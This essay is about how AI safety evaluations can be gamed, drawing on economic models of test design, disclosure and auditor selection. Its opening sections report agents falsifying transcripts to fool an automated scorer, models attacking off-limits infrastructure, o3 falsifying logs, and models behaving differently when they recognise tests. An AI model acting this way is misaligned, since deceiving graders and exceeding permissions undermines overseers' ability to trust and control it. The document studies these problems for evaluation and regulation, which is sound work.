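Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July, when agents were already exchanging messages. It found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Two days later, copies of Sol helped attack another company. The attack does not contradict the finding, because few of the agents were copies of Sol and OpenAI had turned off its usual filters against hacking for the test. But a reader of the assessment would not have expected Sol to take part in such an attack.

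METR also found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the falsifications appeared to be small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, they contradict evaluators' usual assumption that transcripts accurately record what a model did.

METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They could not question the main model involved. They had too much material to analyse by themselves, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its investigators. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

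### Making a pass informative again

Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores next to safety results. AISI has begun to measure the two together, as in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. A regulator can use the awareness score to judge how far to discount a pass, but measuring awareness doesn't improve the test itself.

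One remedy is to make tests more realistic. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where agents had no permission to look. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes that this shows better alignment, partly because Astra may have recognised the test. OpenAI's own figures give this objection some support, since Astra reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored much more often in this test than in the simulated coding work. However, that reasoning was mostly about whether the task was meant to be impossible.

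The simulated coding work is better evidence. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in it 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so openly stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement. But the simulation was not perfectly convincing. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

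Tests built from real conversations can also keep traces of the model that first took part in them. When Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with new ones, how test-like a conversation seemed still depended on which company's model had written the original. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, a clue in 1% of real uses was enough to make testing worthless, so a small difference could matter a lot if a model were trying to deceive its evaluators. They leave open whether better AI will help evaluators build realistic tests more than it helps models detect them.

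Evidence from training can show when a model began to reason about its graders, but it can't always explain why the model stopped. One test in OpenAI's March study put o3 under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of the model's capability training and its release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or only to stop mentioning the grader. The company warns that training a model not to voice such reasoning could hide it.

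Records of real use avoid the problem of making a test realistic. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, inside the company and for customers. But these records exist only once people are using the model, and a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched may behave differently when it thinks it isn't.

The most direct remedy is to examine the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite studies of open models in which researchers used this activity to detect awareness of being tested, and others in which suppressing that awareness changed how the models behaved on safety tests. Anthropic tried suppressing it in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published results, the model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions, but there was little effect on deception, power-seeking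 or self-preservation. Some of the model's good behaviour in misuse tests may therefore have depended on recognising that it was being tested, while its results on deception look more trustworthy.

This kind of experiment comes closest to measuring what a pass is worth, because it estimates how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test. Kovařík and colleagues caution that an advanced model might also learn to make its internal activity less informative, though they think this could be harder than fooling an ordinary benchmark. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need access to models' internals to keep testing for loss of control. Without that access, an outside evaluator of a closed model must rely on the developer to run the experiment and report the result.

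## What can a developer gain by choosing the test?

A developer that chooses its own test can get dangerous models approved without lying about the results, even if the regulator knows exactly how the test works and why the developer chose it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this in a general model of persuasion. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run, but the same arithmetic applies to a developer and a regulator.

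### A test designed to persuade

Suppose a developer and a regulator agree that a new model is 60% likely to be safe, and the regulator will approve it only if that probability is at least 80%. Without a test, the regulator refuses. A test that always revealed whether the model is safe would lead to approval 60% of the time.

The developer can do better with a test that passes every safe model and 37.5% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, all 600 safe ones would pass, and so would 150 of the 400 dangerous ones. A model that passes is then safe with probability 600/750, or exactly 80%, so the regulator approves it, and the approval rate rises to 75%.

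| | No test | Fully revealing test | Developer's best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models approved | 0 of 600 | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Dangerous models approved | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 150 of 400 |
| Share of models approved | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| Regulator's loss | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The last row counts each refusal of a safe model as a loss of 1. An 80% threshold implies that approving a dangerous model is four times as bad, so 150 mistaken approvals give the regulator a loss of 600. It would have lost the same amount by refusing every model, so the developer gets all the benefit of the test.

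This works on a rational regulator because Bayes' rule requires only that the regulator's estimate, averaged over all possible test results, equal its prior. Here the estimated chance that a model is safe will be 80% three quarters of the time and 0% otherwise, which averages 60%. The developer doesn't need the regulator to be more than 80% sure, and it loses nothing when the regulator becomes certain that a model is dangerous, because the regulator would have refused that model anyway. It therefore picks a test that fails a quarter of the models, all of them dangerous, and passes the rest. The regulator can see all this and still has no reason to refuse a model that passes, since that model is 80% likely to be safe. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, a judge who knows that 70% of defendants are innocent convicts 60% of all defendants.

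If q is the prior probability that the model is safe and t is the regulator's threshold, the developer's best test passes all safe models and this share of dangerous ones:

q/(1 − q) × (1 − t)/t

The regulator who bought Test A earlier initially put the chance that the model was safe at 90% and needed 95% to approve it. For that regulator, the formula gives 47% as the share of unsafe models that the developer's preferred test would pass. That test would lead to 947 approvals per 1,000 models, compared with 830 under Test A. Test A reduced the regulator's loss by 430, but the developer's test would not reduce it at all.

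The incentive changes if the regulator would approve the model without a test, or if the developer doesn't need approval. A test can then only hurt the developer, by preventing a release, so the developer's best choice is a test that reveals nothing.

A regulator who overrates the test does worse than one with no test, because a passing model is only just good enough to approve. Suppose the regulator believes the test passes 37.5% of dangerous models, but it actually passes 50%. The regulator then approves 200 dangerous models and loses 800, whereas it would have lost 600 by refusing every model. If it thought every test was perfect, the developer could choose one that passes every model, and the regulator would lose 1,600.

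Real developers can't tune a test this finely, since hardly anyone has measured how often a capability test catches dangerous models. But they can shift the results in the same direction by giving evaluators only a few days and black-box access, which makes a dangerous model more likely to pass and rarely makes a safe one fail. The example also assumes that the developer commits to a test before seeing the result and then reports it truthfully. Hiding results would help the developer only if the regulator failed to allow for it. Against a rational regulator who understands the situation, 75% is the most this developer could achieve, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with less power to commit never does better.

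### When is silence bad news?

If a developer could publish a result and doesn't, the regulator should usually assume the worst. Grossman (1981) explains this with a seller of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may leave the number off the label but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Because buyers reason this way, the seller does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about salesmen who hold back information in *Good News and Bad News*.

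As an example, five developers have privately tested their models and found risks of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If all of them stay silent, the regulator assigns each the average, 50%, so the developers at 10% and 30% gain by publishing. The average for the other three is then 70%, so the developer at 50% publishes too. That leaves an average of 80%, so the developer at 70% also publishes. Only the developer at 90% is still silent, and the regulator can infer its risk from that silence.

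This argument assumes the regulator knows that the developer has a result. Suppose instead that half of developers have run a conclusive test and the rest haven't tested. The regulator starts out 90% sure that any model is safe and approves a model if it is at least 80% sure. Of 1,000 models, 450 have good results, which their developers publish. Another 50 have bad results, which their developers withhold, so the regulator can't tell these models from the 500 untested ones. Of the 550 models without published results, 450 are safe, or 82%. The regulator therefore approves them all, including 50 that their developers know to be dangerous.

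Grossman also assumes that a seller can disclose the facts at almost no cost and that anyone can check them afterwards. He contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient would need years of training to assess. A test for biological weapons skills is closer to the doctor's case because few people can judge the results. Publishing them in full might also help an attacker. A developer with a safe model may therefore have a good reason to say little, which makes it easier for a developer with a dangerous one to do the same without raising suspicion. Publishing also does little for a good developer if almost every model passes the test, because a pass doesn't distinguish its model from a mediocre one.

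Grossman shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers can't check a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down. A seller who refuses to offer a full warranty reveals that the product is worse than it looks. For a developer, the equivalent would be accepting liability for all the harm its model causes. That might work for ordinary faults, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

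### Trying again and stopping early

A developer can make a good test less informative by running trials in private. Test A passes a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the developer can run five independent versions of it and publish any pass, a dangerous model will pass at least one 67% of the time. A regulator who sees the pass and thinks it was the only attempt will lower its risk estimate from 10% to 2.4%. The correct figure is 7%, which is above its limit of 5%. Commissioning several evaluators and publishing only the most favorable report would have the same effect.

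Even publishing every result doesn't solve the problem if the developer decides when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a company that runs one small experiment after another to persuade a regulator. Everyone sees every result, and the company can't control what any experiment shows. It chooses only whether to continue, apply for approval or give up.

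In the earlier example, the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is safe starts at 60% and moves up or down with each result. The developer applies as soon as the estimate reaches 80%, because more research could only put the approval at risk. If the estimate falls, the developer keeps going in the hope of better results. When research is free and quick, it gives up only once the model is certainly dangerous. Because the estimate must average 60%, it has a 75% chance of reaching 80% before it reaches zero. A regulator checking each experiment would find nothing wrong, yet the developer gets the same 75% approval rate as if it had designed the best possible test for persuading the regulator, and the same 37.5% of dangerous models get through.

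When research costs money, the developer gives up sooner. If it stops once the estimate falls to 20%, the estimate will reach 80% first only two times out of three. The developer then abandons a third of the models, and a fifth of those, or about 67 in every 1,000 models overall, were safe. The regulator still gains nothing, because every approval happens at exactly 80%.

Henry and Ottaviani add that the outcome would be the same if the company saw its results in private, provided it could prove them and the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. The regulator could then treat any missing result as a bad one. So a regulator reading a favourable evaluation needs to know how much testing was done, including any the developer did before the official evaluation.

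### Tests that a developer can manipulate

A developer may also change what the test measures. It could train a model on questions similar to the test's, or submit a version with stronger safeguards than customers will get. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) analyse this problem using the example of rigged car emissions tests. They look for the best test a regulator can design when the manufacturer can secretly fake its product's quality, and faking a bigger improvement costs more.

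One proposed answer to faked scores is to set the pass mark above the standard the regulator cares about. Suppose a model's safety score runs from −10 to 10, and any model at 0 or above is safe enough. Each point of faked improvement costs the developer a fifth of what approval is worth, and the regulator sets the pass mark at 5. A developer whose model really scores 0 can just afford to fake a 5. If the model scores below 0, faking a pass would cost more than approval is worth. Every safe model therefore passes and every unsafe one fails, but the safe models that score below 5 pass only because their developers cheat.

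This no longer works when faking is cheaper. If each point costs 8% of the value of approval, then even with the pass mark at 10, the developer of a model scoring −1 could fake a pass for 88% of that value and keep the other 12%. The regulator's best option is to approve such a model 12% of the time when the test is taken honestly, so that the developer gains nothing by cheating. If faking is cheaper still, the regulator also has to reject some safe models at random, because guaranteed approval would make cheating worthwhile.

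A lottery is hard to defend for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, even if it might be tolerable for slightly dirty cars. Faking is probably cheap for frontier models too, because some extra training on test-like questions costs very little compared with what a major release earns. Perez-Richet and Skreta's other remedy, detecting the manipulation, helps most when faking is cheap. A regulator who can see how much faking went on can discount the result accordingly, which makes faking less worthwhile. If faking costs nothing, detection is the only way to learn anything from the test. For AI, detection would mean keeping some questions secret and checking that the model tested is the one released, as Brundage and colleagues expect of auditors at their second assurance level.

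### Which rules can keep out every bad model?

In the economic models so far, a single developer tries to persuade a regulator. A regulator might prefer a rule under which only developers with compliant AI models choose to apply. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out when such a rule can exist.

In the model, each provider knows how its system behaves, but the regulator sees only the results of testing it from outside. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to those results. Under a perfect rule for setting that limit, every provider with a non-compliant system would stay away because it would expect to earn no more than the fee, while every provider with a compliant system would expect to make a profit.

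Singh and colleagues describe a system by its evidence distribution, meaning the probability of each possible test result. They prove that a perfect rule is possible if and only if the distributions of non-compliant systems form a closed, convex set. The set is convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, and closed if a system exactly on the boundary counts as non-compliant.

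Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a provider answers half of all requests with one non-compliant system and half with another. Its expected earnings under any licence are the average of what the two systems would earn separately, so if neither would cover the fee, the mixture won't either. If the regulator's standard counts the mixture as compliant, the rule must therefore either shut out a compliant provider or let in a non-compliant one. The boundary also matters, because expected earnings change smoothly as a system improves and can't jump from a loss to a profit at the exact point where it becomes compliant.

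A limit on a single average meets both conditions. If non-compliance means giving harmful answers at least 10% of the time, then mixing two non-compliant models always produces another one. Checklists usually don't. Suppose a model must give harmful answers less than 10% of the time in biology and also less than 10% of the time in hacking:

| | Harmful answers in biology | Harmful answers in hacking | Result |
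|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 16% | fails |
| Model 2 | 16% | 2% | fails |
| Each request sent to one of them at random | 9% | 9% | passes |

The provider has passed without improving either model. Whether this is cheating depends on the purpose of the limits. The mixture meets them if they exist to hold down average harm, but not if they exist to keep seriously flawed models off the market. An attacker who could tell which model was answering could pick the weaker one for the task.

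The regulator can stop this by also banning every mixture of non-compliant models, but that would exclude some compliant providers. In this example, the two rates would have to add up to less than 10%, so a single model that gave harmful answers 6% of the time in each area would fail despite comfortably meeting both original limits. Replacing the checklist with a weighted average would also satisfy the theorem, but it would let a very good score in one area make up for a bad one in another. That is a serious drawback for dangerous capabilities, since safety in biology doesn't make up for danger in hacking.

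Singh and colleagues also simulated the problem with three banned distributions over three possible results. Each gave two of the results a probability of 35% and the third 30%. A provider that mixed the three distributions equally produced each result a third of the time, which matched none of them. A regulator that checked only for the banned distributions gave it a licence, while one that also banned their mixtures kept it out.

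When the standard does meet the conditions, one workable licence resembles a bet. The provider stakes its entry fee on its own model, and each test answer multiplies the stake. If the standard requires safe answers more than 90% of the time, a moderate bet multiplies the stake by 1.05 for a safe answer and by 0.55 for an unsafe one. A provider whose model gives exactly 90% safe answers would break even on average on each answer. After 100 answers, the licence would be worth about five times the fee if 95 were safe, but a fifth of the fee if only 90 were.

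An ordinary pass-or-fail test can also deter bad providers, but only if failing is expensive enough. A provider that knows its model is non-compliant will still apply if the chance of a false pass, multiplied by the value of approval, exceeds the fee. Test A passes 20% of dangerous models, so the fee would have to be at least 20% of the value of approval to deter these providers. Compliant providers would still apply at any fee below 90% of that value, because Test A passes 90% of safe models. Actual testing fees are far lower. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $600,000 at the top of their range. At that fee, if the model is worth $5 billion to its developer, the test would deter bad applicants only if its false-pass rate were below about 0.012%.

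These results depend on providers knowing whether their models comply and caring only about expected profit. Frontier developers are often unsure whether a model is dangerous, so some would apply in good faith with models that don't comply. Also, no regulator issues licences of this kind. The theorem is more useful for checking a proposed standard. A regulator can ask whether two failing models could be combined into one that passes, and if so, fix the standard before any developer tries it.

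### What a regulator can do, and what it costs

A regulator can deal with much of this by setting the test itself, or at least the standard of proof. Suppose the regulator in the first example could bind itself to approve only models at least 95% likely to be safe, instead of 80%. The developer's best test would then let through 32 dangerous models instead of 150, and the regulator's loss would fall from 600 to about 126. The commitment has to be binding, because the regulator would otherwise be tempted to approve a model that turned out to be 85% likely to be safe, and a developer that expected this would choose a weaker test. Henry and Ottaviani see this kind of commitment in American drug regulation since 1962, when Congress strengthened the Food and Drug Administration's control over drug trials.

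A developer that pays for the research will give up sooner under a stricter standard, because success looks less likely. If the regulator demanded 90% and the developer gave up at 30% instead of 20%, only half of the models would be approved, and a quarter of the safe ones would never reach the market. The regulator would still be better off, with a loss of 350. But Henry and Ottaviani show that the regulator should commit to a somewhat lower standard than it would insist on once the research was under way, to keep the developer from giving up too soon.

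They also argue that when research is expensive enough, society does better if the company controls the process. Their measure of welfare counts the company's gains equally with everyone else's. The argument is also weaker for frontier AI than for drugs, since even a thorough evaluation costs little compared with what a major model earns. Developers lose more from delay than from paying for the evaluation. The effect of a standard also depends on who has to meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard imposed only on companies that adapt a model can make the final product less safe, because the model's original developer then spends less on safety.

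Regulators may also lack the expertise to write good tests and keep them up to date. They could instead let developers propose the tests, but require them to register a plan in advance. The plan states what the evaluator will test, how they will score it and what result would count as dangerous. This stops a developer from quietly rerunning a test or deciding afterwards what the score meant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied to three developers' reports, asks each report to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. It gives full credit only if the report also states whether its authors registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a plan written before the test was built, including the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks.

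A test plan can even predate the model. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried a procedure on 14 existing models, using 11 configurations for each task. On 25 March 2026 they registered the final version, along with a rule for deciding which future models would count. They then ran it on six models released later and treated only the first as a confirmatory test. The study was about research methods, not safety, but a regulator could use the same approach to set a safety test before developers had a model to tailor it to.

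Someone can still get round registration by experimenting first and registering whatever worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The 2026 paper replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because expense used to discourage people from trying again until they got the result they wanted. This seems right for safety tests, where a developer can rerun an automated benchmark as often as it likes. The paper also acknowledges that a registered plan covers just one of a vast number of combinations of prompt, model and settings, so a pass may not hold for the others.

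Registration takes time as well. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for adopting the practice in AI research, cites a survey in which researchers recommended registration overall but reported more stress and longer projects. Developers can also use a public plan to train for the test, which is a reason to lodge the plan with a third party instead of publishing it.

The larger weakness is that a developer can register a bad test. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite the registration of medical trials as a good fit for their model, because it commits the sender to a test and makes the results hard to hide. The developer whose test passes 37.5% of dangerous models could register that test, follow the plan exactly and report everything. Registration is useful to a regulator only if the regulator can also reject a plan that is too weak.

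Finally, a regulator can demand all results, including those from abandoned and internal tests. This removes the benefit of hiding a failure, but it may also lead developers to test less. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) shows that a regulator can be worse off when it sees every result. The model applies to a company that, like the regulator, wants to avoid releasing a dangerous product but will accept more risk.

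Suppose a regulator and a developer both think a model is 85% likely to be safe. The regulator approves models at 80% or above, and the developer would release at 65% or above. The developer can run up to three weak tests, each of which gives the right answer 60% of the time. If the regulator sees every result, one bad result lowers the shared estimate to 79% and two lower it to 72%. At both levels the regulator would refuse a model that the developer still wanted to release. The developer does better by not testing, because the regulator approves the untested model at 85%.

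If the tests are private, the developer can safely run all three. It withdraws the model only if all three go badly, which lowers its own estimate that the model is safe to 63%. Otherwise, it shows the regulator a favourable result. The regulator knows that the developer may be hiding one or two bad results, but a model that reaches the regulator is still 87% likely to be safe. Out of 1,000 models tested this way, the developer would withdraw 87, of which 32 would be dangerous. Both sides are better off than under full disclosure.

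Emeric Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009) reaches a related conclusion from a different argument. When a sceptical regulator can't see how much research a company does, the company has to do more to convince it, and discloses everything it finds. Compulsory disclosure can then make society worse off by reducing the amount of research. Henry finds compulsory disclosure more attractive in other cases, where the company would withhold evidence.

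These findings are a reason not to require developers to disclose every result while letting them decide how much to test. In Herresthal's example, the developer can respond to that rule by running no tests. If the regulator required all three tests and saw every result, it would do better than under either of her arrangements, though the developer would lose some releases it wanted. This requirement is harder to enforce for internal tests, because a regulator can't easily tell whether a developer has run a test it never reported.

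## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can engage in evaluator shopping, for example by hiring several evaluators and publishing only the best result, or by hiring one it expects to be lenient.

### Shopping for a pass

Hiring several evaluators and showing the regulator only a pass has the same effect as rerunning a test in private. The table gives the remaining risk if the regulator starts with a 10% estimate of risk and each evaluator is as accurate as Test A, which passes 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones.

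| Evaluators the developer can try | Dangerous models that get a pass | Safe models that get a pass | Risk after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 9.0% |

A regulator with a 5% limit should therefore refuse the model if the developer could have tried three evaluators. Shopping for a pass is also cheap. If a developer with a dangerous model keeps hiring evaluators until one passes it or five have failed it, the developer will hire 3.4 on average. At $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a basic audit, the evaluations would cost about $2 million.

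If the regulator also saw the hidden reports, it would raise its estimate of the risk to 99%, because one pass and four fails is about 900 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. If evaluators use the same tools and make the same mistakes, the developer gains less by trying more of them, but the regulator also learns less from a second evaluation.

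Publishing every report would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, because the developer could commission one evaluation and publish it. If the evaluator passes 60% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 6.9% risk of being dangerous, about the same as when a developer shows only the best of five reports from stricter evaluators. The regulator would have to know the evaluator's error rates to discount the pass correctly, and those figures don't exist for AI evaluators.

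### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Under a 1996 court order, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000.

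Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
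- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These "back-checks" typically took place ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would not attract attention.

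The results for all pollutants together allow a rough estimate of what a favourable report was worth:

| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Violations reported as compliant, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that an auditor reported a violation as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant was a violation | 34% | 8% |

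The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. On that assumption, the likelihood ratio of a favourable reading fell from 0.65 to 0.14, so a favourable reading went from weak to fairly strong evidence of compliance.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had chosen them, so the improvement was not due to better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. For particles in smoke, 39% of the assigned auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

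Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, which was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

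The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped, since assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could still take a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business even with back-checks. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

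Gujarat's regulator made random assignment a requirement in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network to which the four economists belong. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator also adopted fees set in advance. (3ie helped to fund the study.)

Dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure than smoke. If a back-check contradicts an auditor's smoke reading, the auditor was probably wrong, but two evaluators may disagree about an AI model simply because one had a better test harness. Gujarat also had 34 to 42 audit firms to choose from, far more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where they need time to learn a client's business, which is probably true of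 frontier AI. But the conflict of interest is the same. The economists believed that it existed in every market for third-party audits, and in all the markets they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

### Credit ratings and flat fees

The best-known failure of this kind involved credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for a bundle of mortgages from one agency would go to another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

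Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how credit rating agencies' incentives affected their ratings. The first found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The second compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both are consistent with what happened in Gujarat.

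After the crisis, reformers proposed that rating agencies charge a flat fee in advance, whatever rating they gave. A flat fee removes the reward for inflating a grade, but it doesn't determine how much the agency reveals. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Asseyer and Weksler (2022) point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that this can mean revealing nothing useful if sellers already know the quality of their products.

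Suppose five sellers have products worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to buyers, who can't tell them apart. The certifier charges 50 and gives everyone who pays the same certificate. If all five pay, certified products sell for their average value of 50. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so no seller gains by refusing to pay. The certifier collects 250, the full value of all five products, and buyers learn nothing. If it instead charged a flat fee to publish a product's true value, the weaker sellers wouldn't pay, and it could earn at most 112.5, by charging the best three sellers 37.5 each.

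If some products were so bad that buyers would avoid them, the certifier would refuse to certify those but still tell buyers nothing about the rest. By the same logic, a profit-seeking AI certifier would issue only a pass, with no further detail, at the lowest standard that regulators and customers would accept.

A flat fee may make the certifier less informative. In the example, a certifier that could charge each seller the value it found would earn the same 250 while publishing everything. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove more generally that in markets of this type, banning fees that depend on the result doesn't reduce the certifier's profit, because it can make up the loss by revealing less. Their model assumes that certifiers never award a grade they know to be wrong, so it leaves out the main reason for flat fees. It still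 shows that a flat fee should come with rules about what the evaluator must report, because the finding no longer holds when the certifier can't choose what to reveal.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, yet Gujarat's auditors competed hard and hid violations. The difference is probably that buyers in his model pay more for a product they know to be better, so good sellers look for a certifier who can prove their quality. Gujarat's plants only had to appear to meet a legal limit, so they wanted the cheapest report that would do it. A developer that needs a pass to release its model is in much the same position as those plants.

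Frontier developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are. Asseyer and Weksler study sellers who are similarly uninformed about their own products. Their certifier offers a very precise test at a price that only some sellers pay. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller without a certificate skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. A less precise test that every seller takes can give buyers more information. Voluntary evaluation can leave the same uncertainty about AI models, which a law could avoid by requiring developers to have their models tested and publish the results.

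### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need sufficient access to the model, computing power and time. They must control the scope of the evaluation, its methods and how they present the results, and be open about those methods. Kalkar and colleagues cite the standard's rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Under the Forum's later open letter on embedded evaluators, developers may pay for the evaluation, provided that the fee does not depend on the findings.

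These conditions make each evaluation more trustworthy, but they can't prevent developers from shopping for a favorable result. A developer could hire five evaluators who all meet the conditions and publish only one of their reports. To rule this out, developers would have to declare every evaluator they had hired to test a model, including any whose work they stopped early.

METR goes further than the Forum requires and refuses money from frontier developers. It therefore has no fee to lose by publishing bad news, but it still needs the companies to give it access to their models. Adan and colleagues cite the argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if no one asks them to. Across 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa, they judged teams that designed their own tests but relied on others' infrastructure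 to be at most partially independent. This result follows partly from their definition, which makes control of infrastructure a condition of independence. However, METR itself has admitted that it needs good relations with the companies it assesses.

In September 2026 a dispute broke out over evaluators' personal and professional ties to AI companies. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out METR. One of the leaders of its Hugging Face investigation is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety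 officials said that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

METR's answer about timing is relevant but doesn't address the general problem. A rule about shares would not cover a spouse's seat on a nonprofit board, or an evaluator's friends and former colleagues at the company. Stricter rules would exclude many people who know enough to do the work. A reasonable compromise would be to disclose such ties in every report and keep anyone who has them off evaluations of that company.

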